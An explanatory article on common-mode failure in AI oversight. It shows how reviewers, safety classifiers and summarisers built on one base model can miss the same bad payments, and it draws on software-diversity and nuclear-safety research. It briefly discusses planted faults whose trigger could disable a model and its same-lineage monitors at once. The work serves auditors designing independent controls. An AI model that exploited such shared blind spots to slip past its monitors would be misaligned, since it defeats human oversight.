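# Testing what happens to AI controls when the model beneath them fails

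## How one model can sit beneath many controls

A common-mode failure occurs when one shared cause makes several safeguards fail in the same way at the same time. A typical example is a pair of cooling pumps on one power supply. Either pump can replace the other if it breaks, but a power cut stops both. AI systems now face this risk because organisations use AI models to check the work of other AI models. The worker and its checkers may all come from the same trained model, so a fault in that model can cause errors in all of them at once.

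Auditors call any step that should stop or catch a wrong action a control, such as a second reviewer or a spending limit. All the controls that an action passes through make up its control stack, and a control is model-based if an AI model produces its verdict. Counting the controls in a stack is easier than working out how many would still function when the underlying model is wrong, because a chart of the process may not show which controls rely on which model.

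### From one base model to several tools

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training has tuned to produce text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build one. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet, for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad information but isn't specialised for a particular task. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Hardly anyone spends that on a single use, and *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) notes that a model this expensive has to be reused many times to recover its cost.

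The later stages need less computing power. Developers fine-tune the base model by training it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning to reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Then they put software around it. An agent is a model plus tools, memory and code that lets it take actions, such as filling in a payment form. A reviewer can be the same model with a prompt to look for errors in a draft, and a summariser can be the same model with another prompt. These prompts don't change the model's weights.

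Building a safety classifier, which sorts content into acceptable and unacceptable, usually involves some further training of an existing model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes classifiers that the company made by fine-tuning its own gpt-oss models, which anyone can download. They take a written policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with reasoning. OpenAI presents classifiers as one of several layers of defence. An organisation that runs its assistant on gpt-oss and screens the output with gpt-oss-safeguard has two layers, but both are built on the same base model.

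Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. It refers to any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, which is close to what "base model" means here. They warned that every adapted model inherits the original's defects, and that reuse on this scale creates single points of failure. They were mostly concerned with many separate products sharing one flaw. A shared flaw is worse in a control stack, because the second product is there to catch the first one's errors.

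### A payment assistant and its six controls

Take a company that uses an AI assistant to draft payments to suppliers. The assistant takes in invoices, purchase orders and delivery records, matches them, and drafts a payment with a payee, an account number and an amount. The company has six controls:

- (a) a second copy of the same model, with instructions to review the draft;
- (b) a classifier, fine-tuned from the same base model, that labels each draft as normal or suspicious;
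- (c) another vendor's model, which reviews the draft separately;
- (d) fixed limits on the amount, and a list of approved payees with their account numbers;
- (e) a member of staff who approves the payment after reading a summary that the model has written;
- (f) a monthly reconciliation, in which accounts staff compare the company's books with its bank statements.

Suppose a duplicate invoice arrives with altered payee details, and the assistant drafts a payment for it. This case comes from *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026), which works through the audit of a similar procurement agent. Controls (a), (b) and (c) all depend on a model detecting that something is wrong. Control (d) instead compares one account number with another, so a fault in the model cannot change the result, provided that the model cannot edit the list. However, control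 (d) does not stop a wrong payment to an approved supplier if the amount is below the limit.

Control (e) is deceptive because it looks like a human check on paper. Ghanem and Al-Bander reasonably treat a person who re-performs a check as sharing no components with the AI system, but the approver in (e) re-performs nothing. If the summary omits the change of account number, the approver cannot notice it. It would be a different control if the same employee had the original invoice open.

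Control (f)'s great strength is that it uses the bank's own record, but it comes up to a month late, after the money has gone. Accounts staff compare the bank statement with the books, so if the assistant posts its own payments to the books, a wrong payment that it has posted accurately will match the statement exactly.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade auditors from 0 to 3, with higher grades for sharing less with the system they audit. A model that audits invoices drafted by a model from the same family gets 0. An internal audit team also gets 0 if it repeats the matching with a second agent that uses the same model family and the same connections to company data. The grade is based only on structure, and they measured no deployed system, so it doesn't show how many bad invoices the second agent would miss. It does rightly leave anyone who relies on the second agent to prove that it is an independent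 check.

### How controls come to share a cause

A model's lineage consists of its base model, its training data, any models whose outputs it was trained on, and its provider. Two controls can share lineage in several ways, some of which are hard to identify from a contract.

In the simplest case, two systems run on identical weights, as the assistant and control (a) do. A second copy still has some value. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so an error in one run may not recur in the next, and a prompt to look for errors can bring out something that the drafting prompt did not. But a fact missing from the weights is missing from both copies, unless someone supplies it in the prompt.

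Controls can also depend on models from the same family, and vendor and product names are unreliable guides to whether they do. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, lists the base model of each classifier it covers. Meta built its Llama Guard classifiers on its own Llama models, but NVIDIA also built its guard model on Meta's Llama 3.1. A company with a Llama-based assistant could therefore buy NVIDIA's classifier as the "other vendor" in control (c) and get a model related to the one in control (b). Conversely, *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a small Meta classifier, Llama Prompt Guard 2, that is based on mDeBERTa, a model from outside the Llama family. Models can also be related through several rounds of fine-tuning. *ExpGuard* (2026) records that Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 into the first Llama Guard, which other developers then fine-tuned into Aegis-Guard.

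Developers assume that a fine-tuned model inherits some properties of its base model. In the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, OpenAI applied its earlier worst-case risk estimates for the gpt-oss models to the new classifiers without repeating the work, because the classifiers were fine-tunes of those models and OpenAI had added no biological or cybersecurity data. This is a sensible way to judge dangerous capabilities, and an auditor can reason the same way about weaknesses. However, *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* warns that fine-tuning for a specific task may only superficially hide the effects of an inherited bias. A classifier could then do well on its own test set and still be biased on cases the test set doesn't include.

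A third route is distillation, which needs no common base model. Developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". *ExpGuard* includes an example, a classifier descended from Llama 2 and trained on labels from OpenAI's GPT-4. Where GPT-4 had labelled a case wrongly, the classifier learned the wrong label. An inventory that lists only base models would show this classifier as unrelated to a GPT-4 assistant.

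Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that different base models often draw on overlapping data such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If a false belief is common online, models from rival companies may all pick it up. The experiments in *Picking on the Same Person* are consistent with this. When different systems shared training data, the same people appeared more likely to get the bad result from each of them.

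Reid and colleagues also list similar training methods, in particular reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's preferences decide which outputs earn a reward. If two developers hire the same people to score outputs, or use the same model to do it, their models learn to satisfy the same preferences and exploit the same oversights. This point about shared graders is an inference from how the training works, and it has less direct support than the other routes.

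The last route is a common provider. Developers keep changing models after release, often by further fine-tuning, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. If the assistant, the reviewer and the summariser all call one provider's service, a single update can alter all three at once. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that controls can also share hosting, guardrails and the connectors that fetch data. They cite a provider of verification services that had to exclude 82 of 3,413 public web addresses from its own measurements because its software might have read only part of each page. A connector that cut off long invoices in this way would give the same incomplete document to every control that uses it, including the fixed rules of control (d).

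Buyers often cannot learn the lineage, in which case Ghanem and Al-Bander cap the grade at 1 under the rule "unknown is not independent". Even full disclosure would not prove that the controls are independent. Tieman and Markou argue in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) that differences in provider, architecture or training procedure do not guarantee different behaviour, and that a reviewer with the same weaknesses adds redundancy in name only. An auditor can use lineage to decide where to look for a shared fault, but needs tests to measure how often the controls fail together.

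### Four kinds of fault

The simplest fault is an outage. When the provider's servers stop responding, the assistant drafts nothing and suppliers begin to ask where their money is, so staff will notice. But if the payment software releases a draft whenever a reviewer fails to answer in time, an outage of the reviewer silently removes a control.

A systematic bias is a consistent lean in one direction. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) reports one in systems that decide a case in a single pass, which defaulted to overturning the earlier decision whether or not the case met the criteria. In the payment example, suppose the base model tends to accept invoices that resemble ones the company has already paid. A duplicate invoice does, so the assistant drafts the payment, and controls (a) and (b) probably pass it for the same reason.

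A knowledge gap is information missing from the model's training, such as a tax rule that changed after the developers collected their data. It involves no bias, and the model may do well on everything else. Developers can narrow such gaps by connecting the model to a database of recent facts, but if every control uses the same database, they all share its errors.

The fourth kind is a planted fault, which someone deliberately puts into the model. The model handles every invoice normally, including test invoices, until a particular condition triggers the fault. If the fault is in the base model, controls (a) and (b) may inherit both the fault and its trigger, so the payment that triggers it in the assistant could disable both controls at the same time. Experiments are needed to determine whether the fault survives the further training used to produce (b).

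An outage leaves verdicts missing. With the other three faults, every verdict arrives on time and in the correct format, and the verdicts agree. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, points out that a shared failure looks the same as successful corroboration to anyone monitoring the outputs. Reid and colleagues, of the same institute, illustrate this with an invented fraud-detection system of five agents, all fine-tuned from one base model. A new fraud scheme uses wording that the base model consistently misclassifies. All five agents miss it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Human auditors find the pattern only after the losses. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* cites similar behaviour from work by Gu and colleagues on groups of AI agents, in which shared deficiencies led every agent to give the same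 wrong answer confidently.

Keeping the five agents from seeing one another's verdicts would not help, because each makes the error alone. Reid and colleagues distinguish this failure from conformity, where agents talk each other into an error. The human in control (e) is not well placed to catch the error either, since people tend to trust AI output without enough scrutiny (automation bias), and three green ticks above a tidy summary give them little reason to open the invoice.

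Ordinary performance figures also offer limited reassurance. A control's miss rate is the share of bad cases it lets through, and even if every control has a low miss rate, they could all miss the same cases. A company with these six controls therefore needs to know which of them would still catch the wrong payment if the base model failed in one of the silent ways, and how an auditor could find that out before the company learns it from a supplier or a thief.

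## Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose a tester sends 10,000 bad payments past the company's three model-based controls, (a), (b) and (c), and each control misses 1,000 of them, a miss rate of 10%. Any one control can hold a payment, so a bad payment gets through only if all three miss it. The share of bad payments that all three miss is the joint miss rate. Given these results, it could be as high as 10%, or 1,000 payments, because all three controls may have missed the same ones. Multiplying the three miss rates gives only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or ten payments.

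Multiplying miss rates is correct only if the controls err independently. This means that a bad payment that (a) misses is no more likely than any other bad payment to get past (b). Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, complain that reliability calculations for groups of AI agents routinely state this assumption but rarely test it. Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with pumps and flight software, and they developed most of the theory.

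### Two controls and their correlation

Write $p_1$ for the miss rate of the first control, $p_2$ for that of the second, and $p_{12}$ for the share of bad cases that both miss. Then

$$p_{12} = p_1 p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the joint miss rate if the controls miss independently. The second is the covariance of the misses, which is the actual joint miss rate minus the first term. φ (phi) is the error correlation. To calculate it, the tester makes one column per control, enters 1 for each miss and 0 for each catch, and takes the ordinary correlation coefficient of the two columns. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated, 1 if the columns are identical, and negative if each control tends to catch what the other misses. The square root is the product of the two columns' standard deviations.

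For two controls that each miss 10%, the square root equals 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09φ. A correlation of φ = 0.1 raises it from 1% to 1.9%. The relative increase is larger for better controls. If each misses 1%, independence predicts a joint miss rate of 0.01%, but the same correlation raises it to about 0.11%, eleven times as high.

A low φ can also hide complete overlap. If the miss rates differ, φ cannot reach 1, because the weaker control must miss some cases that the stronger one catches. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the largest possible value, with $p_1$ as the smaller miss rate:

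$$\varphi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

With miss rates of 1% and 10%, the maximum φ is about 0.30. At that value, the weaker control misses everything the stronger one misses and so adds no protection, yet most readers would call a correlation of 0.30 modest. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that this dependence on miss rates can even reverse the apparent order of two test conditions. An auditor who reports φ should therefore also report the joint miss rate.

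Correlation is harmful here because the controls back each other up. In a process where every step has to succeed, positive correlation raises the chance of overall success because the failures fall together in fewer runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues show this for two steps. False alarms bunch in the same way. If three controls each wrongly hold 5% of good payments, together they would hold about 14% if their errors were independent, but only 5% if their errors were identical. A stack of nearly identical controls therefore interrupts the accounts department less often than a diverse stack does, and staff may well prefer it.

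### A cause that defeats all three

Now suppose 200 of the 10,000 bad payments break a tax rule that none of the three models learned in training, so all three controls miss them. Each control also misses 800 of the other 9,800, about 8.16%, independently of the other two. Every control still has a miss rate of 10%, so its own test report looks the same as before.

All three controls miss about five of the 9,800 ordinary bad payments (9,800 × 0.0816³). They also miss the 200 from the shared cause, so about 205 payments get through. The joint miss rate is about 2.05%, roughly twenty times the 0.1% expected from multiplying the individual miss rates. Yet the correlation between any two controls is small. A pair misses about 265 payments together, or 2.65%, and solving the formula for φ gives (0.0265 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.18.

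Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, sets out the general case. Let *c* be the share of bad cases in which the shared cause is present, *a* the miss rate of each control on the remaining cases, and *n* the number of controls. Then

$$\text{joint miss rate} = c + (1-c)\,a^n$$

As *n* grows, the second part approaches zero while the first stays constant. A fourth control of the same kind lowers the joint miss rate to 2.004%. Adding more cannot bring it below 2%, because they all have the same knowledge gap.

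Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar result for whole populations of agents. In their model, sharing a foundation model sets a minimum level of risk for the system, however many agents there are. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it supports the structure of the argument but does not establish how large that minimum is.

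Improving the individual controls doesn't help much either. Suppose the developers cut each control's ordinary misses from 800 to 300, which halves its miss rate to 5%. The joint miss rate falls only from 2.05% to 2.003%, while φ rises from 0.18 to 0.39 because the shared cause now accounts for a larger part of each control's misses. Anyone who tracked φ alone would think the stack had deteriorated. The money would be better spent on one control that the shared cause doesn't affect. Even if it missed 10% of the 205 remaining payments, the joint miss rate would drop to about 0.2%.

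### The beta factor

Reliability engineers usually summarise a shared cause with one number, the beta factor. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) defines it for a group of parallel parts that can each do the job, as the probability that, when one part fails, a common cause has made the others fail too. In the payment example, the shared cause accounts for 200 of each control's 1,000 misses, so the beta factor is 0.2. Engineers can multiply a part's failure rate by the beta factor to estimate how often the whole group fails from a common cause.

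Littlewood quotes earlier work on hardware where the available data put the factor between 0.07 and 0.4. In an example from that work, a system of three components works as long as two of them work, and it must fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If the components failed independently, each could fail on 1.8% of demands. With realistic common causes of failure, each has to stay below about 0.5%.

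The method works only if common-cause failures are a fixed proportion of all failures, and Littlewood doubts that they are. Testing and repair might remove single-channel faults but leave common ones, which would raise the beta factor as the components improve. He found little hard evidence either way. The beta factor of the payment controls does rise in this way, from 0.2 to 0.4, when their ordinary misses fall. It would also be rash to apply the hardware range to language models, which fail for different reasons than valves do.

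The symbol β can be confusing because Chen and others use it for the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong, and not for the beta factor. In the payment example, the beta factor is 0.2 and the all-wrong rate, which here is the same as the joint miss rate, is 0.0205.

### Hard cases make separate errors coincide

Controls can fail together even without a shared cause of this sort. Around 1985, NASA was interested in running several versions of critical software side by side, each written by a separate team, in the hope that the versions would fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that they generally would not, even if the teams had no contact.

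They imagined the population of all programs that programmers might write to one specification. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) (theta) be the share of those programs that fail on it. Later authors call θ the difficulty of the input. Two programs picked at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)², so on any given input they are independent. In use, however, inputs of varying difficulty arrive, and the chance that both programs fail is the average of θ² over those inputs:

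$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Here *E* is the average over inputs and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty varies. The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. One program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, and a hard input is more likely to make the other program fail too.

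Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, not the 0.25 that multiplying gives. The effect is far stronger when most inputs are trivial and a few are hard. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which every program handles 99% of inputs correctly and the remaining 1% vary in difficulty. One program fails with probability 0.0058. Squaring this gives about 0.00003, but the chance that two programs both fail is 0.0037, over a hundred times higher. The second program therefore prevents only about a third of the first one's failures.

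The same thing can happen with payments. Suppose 90% of bad payments are easy and 10% are hard, and each control misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Each control again misses 10% overall. The controls have no common blind spot, and they err independently on any one payment. The table compares this stack's joint miss rate with those of the two earlier stacks.

| Number of controls | Independent errors | Shared cause in 2% of cases | Easy and hard cases |
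|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% | 3.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% | 1.68% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% | 0.50% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.00% | 0.03% |

For a pair of controls, φ is 0.25 in the last column and 0.18 in the shared-cause column. Despite its higher correlation, the stack in the last column keeps improving as the company adds controls, while the shared-cause stack stops improving at a 2% miss rate. A positive φ alone doesn't show that two controls share a cause, because hard cases defeat many checkers whatever their lineage. Researchers apply a difficulty adjustment to correct for this.

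Adjusting for difficulty can hide the fault that the tester is looking for. In the theory, a shared cause is a group of cases with θ equal to 1. Suppose a tester rates the difficulty of each payment by how many models miss it. If those models have a common ancestor, every payment in their shared blind spot will count as hard, and the misses will be put down to difficulty instead of the shared cause. Difficulty depends on which checkers are used to measure it, so the tester has to choose them with care.

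Eckhardt and Lee studied groups of software versions that decide by majority vote, which are weaker than a stack in which any control can stop the payment. They had no data, so they assumed an average failure rate of two in 10,000 and a distribution of difficulty that they thought plausible. Under those assumptions, a group needed seventeen versions to get its failure rate below one in a billion, rather than the five it would have needed if versions failed independently. On inputs where more than half the population of versions fails, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. A company takes on this additional risk if it lets a majority of reviewers decide whether to hold a payment, instead of letting any one reviewer hold it.

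### When different methods beat independence

The variance term cannot be negative because both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller removed that restriction in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They let the two versions come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. On a given input, both versions fail with probability θ<sub>A</sub>(*x*)θ<sub>B</sub>(*x*). Averaging over inputs gives

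$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance, Cov, is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In that case, both methods miss the same input less often than they would if their misses were independent.

Suppose half of the bad payments have an altered account number and half have an inflated amount. A model reviewer misses 18% of the altered accounts and 2% of the inflated amounts, while a rule-based check misses 2% and 18%. Each misses 10% overall, so multiplying their miss rates suggests that both would miss 1% of the bad payments. If their errors are independent within each type of bad payment, both actually miss 0.18 × 0.02 = 0.36%. Under the same assumption, two model reviewers with the same weaknesses would both miss 1.64%.

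Littlewood proved a similar result for hardware, where variation in operating conditions takes the place of variation in difficulty. If the conditions that are harsh for one type of pump are mild for another, a mixed pair can also fail together less often than independence would predict. In both settings the advantage comes from the two components having different weaknesses. A model from a second vendor won't provide that advantage if it tends to miss the same invoices, however different the two companies are.

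These formulas describe averages over everything a method might produce, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that the difficulty function is practically impossible to estimate for ordinary software, because it would require writing a large number of independent programs. Estimating it is much cheaper with language models. Chen measured 67 models from 21 providers on several benchmarks for about $111 in usage charges. The models are not a random sample, but the tester can at least see which cases are hard for which models.

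### The effective number of votes

Another common summary turns correlation into a head count. Suppose *n* judges (language models that assess another system's work) each score a payment, and the company takes the average. If their errors are independent and each has variance σ², the average has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ (rho), the variance is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. Dividing σ² by this gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally steady:

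$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a ρ of 0.18, three judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and ten are equivalent to 3.8. However many judges are added, this effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 5.6.

The formula applies only to judges with equal weights, equal variances and the same correlation between every pair. More importantly, it describes how much an average varies, whereas a control stack fails when every control misses the same case, so using it to estimate the joint miss rate can greatly understate the risk. If the three controls in the shared-cause example were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, their joint miss rate would be 0.1 to the power 2.2, or about 0.6%, but it is actually 2.05%. For ten controls, the same reasoning gives about 0.02%, less than a hundredth of the true 2%.

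Yang proposes starting from the observed joint miss rate instead and calculating how many independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, would produce it. This count is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The three controls with a shared cause come out at 1.69 layers and the ten at 1.70, so the seven additional controls together add about 0.01 of a layer. Testers can calculate the count only after running the whole stack on the same cases.

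### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

Auditors can't measure controls two at a time and then calculate how often all of them miss together, as a small example shows. Let *X* and *Y* be two controls whose verdicts on bad cases are fair coin flips, with 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. A third control, *Z*, follows one of two rules. Under the first, it misses only when *X* and *Y* differ, and under the second, only when they agree. The four rows below are equally likely.

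| *X* | *Y* | *Z* misses if they differ | *Z* misses if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under either rule, the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 each appear once for any two of the three controls. Every pair is therefore independent, with a correlation of zero, and each control misses half the cases. All three can miss together only in the last row. This never happens under the first rule and happens in a quarter of cases under the second. If the three controls were mutually independent, it would happen in one eighth of cases.

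The problem also arises with better controls, such as the original three, which each have a miss rate of 10% and a joint miss rate of 2.65% for each pair. It might be that no payment gets past all three, or that every payment that gets past two also gets past the third. The joint miss rate of all three could be anything from 0 to 2.65%, and more pairwise data would not narrow that range. Chen credits classical probability theory for the general result that, for three or more models, no statistic based on pairwise correlations can determine how often all of them are wrong.

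Analysts often estimate the joint miss rate by modelling the dependence between controls. A standard choice, the Gaussian copula, assumes that a control misses when a hidden, normally distributed score crosses a threshold, and it correlates these scores across controls. The model can exactly match the rate at which each pair of controls misses together. But Chen shows that when misses have a shared cause, the model's predicted joint miss rate falls towards zero as controls are added, while the true rate stays at a floor above zero. In his measurements on difficult mathematics questions, the model also underestimated the joint miss rate.

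More data won't reveal the mistake, because the analyst sees only an estimate that becomes more precise. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if a fitted model of this kind is too optimistic, its confidence interval narrows around the wrong number as the sample grows, until it almost certainly excludes the true value.

### What an auditor can claim without assuming independence

One bound holds whatever the dependence. A case that gets past every control also gets past the best one, so the joint miss rate is at most the smallest single miss rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the two-sided version, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, for the chance that every agent in a group succeeds. Applied to misses, with miss rates $p_1$ to $p_n$, it is

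$$\max\!\left(0,\ \sum_i p_i-(n-1)\right)\ \le\ \text{joint miss rate}\ \le\ \min_i p_i$$

If three controls each have a 10% miss rate, the rate at which all three miss together is between 0 and 10%. Assuming 10% is safe, but it gives the company no credit for the second and third controls. Bhardwaj and colleagues face the same problem with chains of agents. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, the rate at which all four succeed could be as low as zero.

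To say more, the auditor needs either more measurements or more assumptions. For the shared-cause stack, each step gives the following result.

| What the auditor knows or assumes | Joint miss rate of the three controls |
|---|---|
| The three miss rates | 0 to 10% |
| The miss rates and the joint miss rate of every pair | 0 to 2.65% |
| The miss rates, plus a shared cause in 2% of cases and independence in the rest | 2.05% |
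| The miss rates, plus full independence | 0.1% |

The second row requires no assumption about how the controls depend on each other, yet it cuts the upper limit by almost three quarters. The third row is exact if the auditor has described the shared cause correctly. The figure in the last row is the lowest, but it is incorrect.

Bhardwaj and colleagues extend the second row to larger groups. They list every possible combination of successes and failures, then use a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to find the probabilities that fit the measured rates but give the worst final result. They enter the measured rates as ranges to allow for sampling error. In their data on four agents in a chain, adding success rates for groups of three to those for single agents and pairs raised the guaranteed success rate of the whole chain from 25% to 41%.

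The simplest approach is to run the whole stack on the same bad cases and count how many get past every control. This requires no theory of how the controls' failures are related, but it requires many cases. Multiplication gave a miss rate of 0.1%, or one in 1,000. According to a calculation in Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence that a failure rate is no worse than that takes about 4,600 trials without a failure. If the company ran 4,600 representative bad payments through the shared-cause stack, about 94 would get past all three controls.

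The test must be representative because Bhardwaj and colleagues limit any such guarantee to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents tested. An update to the base model therefore voids it. The count also covers only causes that the test cases trigger, so it would not include a planted fault whose trigger appears in none of the 4,600 payments.

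## What software and nuclear safety learned about diverse backups

Eckhardt and Lee's theory explained why separately written programs fail together, but they had no data on how often this happens. Knight and Leveson (1986) set out to measure it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They studied N-version programming, which means running such programs side by side and taking a majority vote. Engineers were already using pairs of separately written programs in the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in railway signalling around Gothenburg.

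### Twenty-seven programs, one specification

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read radar reflections, decide whether to launch an interceptor, and output 240 intermediate results. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers used a different set for each program because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared.

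Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random cases, which they equated to about twenty years of use. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases.

To test independence, they used the individual failure rates to calculate *P*, the chance that two or more programs would fail on the same case if failures were independent. They then compared the actual number of such cases, *K*, with the number expected in *n* cases:

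$$z = \frac{K - nP}{\sqrt{nP(1-P)}}$$

If the programs failed independently, more than one would be expected to fail on about 126 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed at once. The resulting *z* is 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

Distance between the programmers made no visible difference to how often their programs failed together. One Irvine program failed on all 323 cases where one Virginia program failed, although independence would predict less than one joint failure. The Irvine program failed 936 times in all, so φ for the pair is only 0.59, the maximum possible for those two failure rates.

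About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. Knight and Leveson blamed these errors on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics and found no ambiguity in the specification. They suggested that compilers and tests may catch individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions. If so, testing would raise the beta factor, as Littlewood suspected it might.

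### The critics and the reply

Nearly all the published criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them almost five years later, with some irritation, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment measured only the quality of a "casual programming process" and its "classroom programmers", and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. The critics also used students in their own experiments. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 cases were only an entry check for the experiment.

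The critics also cited a contrary result from UCLA, where six teams had written a flight-control program in six languages. Only one identical pair appeared among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. But a voter compares outputs, and two different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input. Knight and Leveson found no sign that anyone had tested the six programs for independent failure. They added that the 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the six designs were practically the same.

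Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a vote gives a wrong answer only if the majority makes the same error, whereas Knight and Leveson counted any coincident failures. The two replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Who is right depends on whether the system has a safe fallback. The Gothenburg signals have one, since they turn red if the two programs disagree. The objection doesn't apply to the payment controls, because a reviewer can miss a bad payment only by passing it, so reviewers who miss the same payment make the same error.

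Replication is better evidence than any of these arguments. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) examined programs from a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 versions, using a process close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, the NASA group also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Knight and John Kelly, one of his critics, were among the paper's co-authors.

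### How much the extra versions still helped

Knight and Leveson did not claim that extra versions were useless. Their reply gives average failure rates for single programs and for groups of three that vote. The last column below adds the failure rate a group of three would have if its programs had the same average failure rate as the single programs but failed independently.

| Experiment | One program | Three programs, voting | Three if independent |
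|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia and Irvine, 27 programs | 0.07% | 0.004% | 0.00015% |
| NASA, 20 programs | 0.6% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Kelly at UCLA, 18 programs | 27% | 20% | 18% |

In the first experiment, voting removed about 94% of failures, but the remaining failure rate was more than twenty times what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. The NASA programs came much closer to the rate expected from independent failures. Voting helped Kelly's programs little, mostly because they were wrong so often that the majority would frequently have been wrong even if their errors had been independent. His test inputs may also have been unusually difficult.

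Diversity helped in all three cases, but nobody could have predicted from the individual failure rates how much it would help. That is a serious problem for systems that must almost never fail. US aviation rules, for example, are usually taken to allow a critical system no more than one failure in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at such low rates.

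Cost was the other obstacle, because N versions cost roughly N times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions of one specification. If the same model writes them all, they will have even more in common than versions written by 27 students.

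### Assuming that the shared software fails

Nuclear regulators require the analyst to assume that the shared software has failed and then look for equipment that would still protect the plant. They do not try to estimate how much diversity helps. Preckshot set out the procedure for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1994 in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (NUREG/CR-6303).

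A reactor protection system usually has several redundant divisions, often four, that do the same job. In older analog equipment, common-mode failures mostly came from slow processes such as corrosion. Wyman and Johnson's *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* notes that such hardware failures are often spread out in time. By contrast, four copies of one program can fail together without warning.

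The analysis has six main steps:

1. Divide the system into blocks. A block is the smallest part whose internal failure will not credibly spread to other parts. Two programs on one computer normally belong to the same block, because Preckshot considers it hard to defend a separation that relies on the operating system.
2. Decide which blocks count as identical. The analyst has to treat them as identical unless the chance of a common failure is acceptably low, and has to document the reasons.
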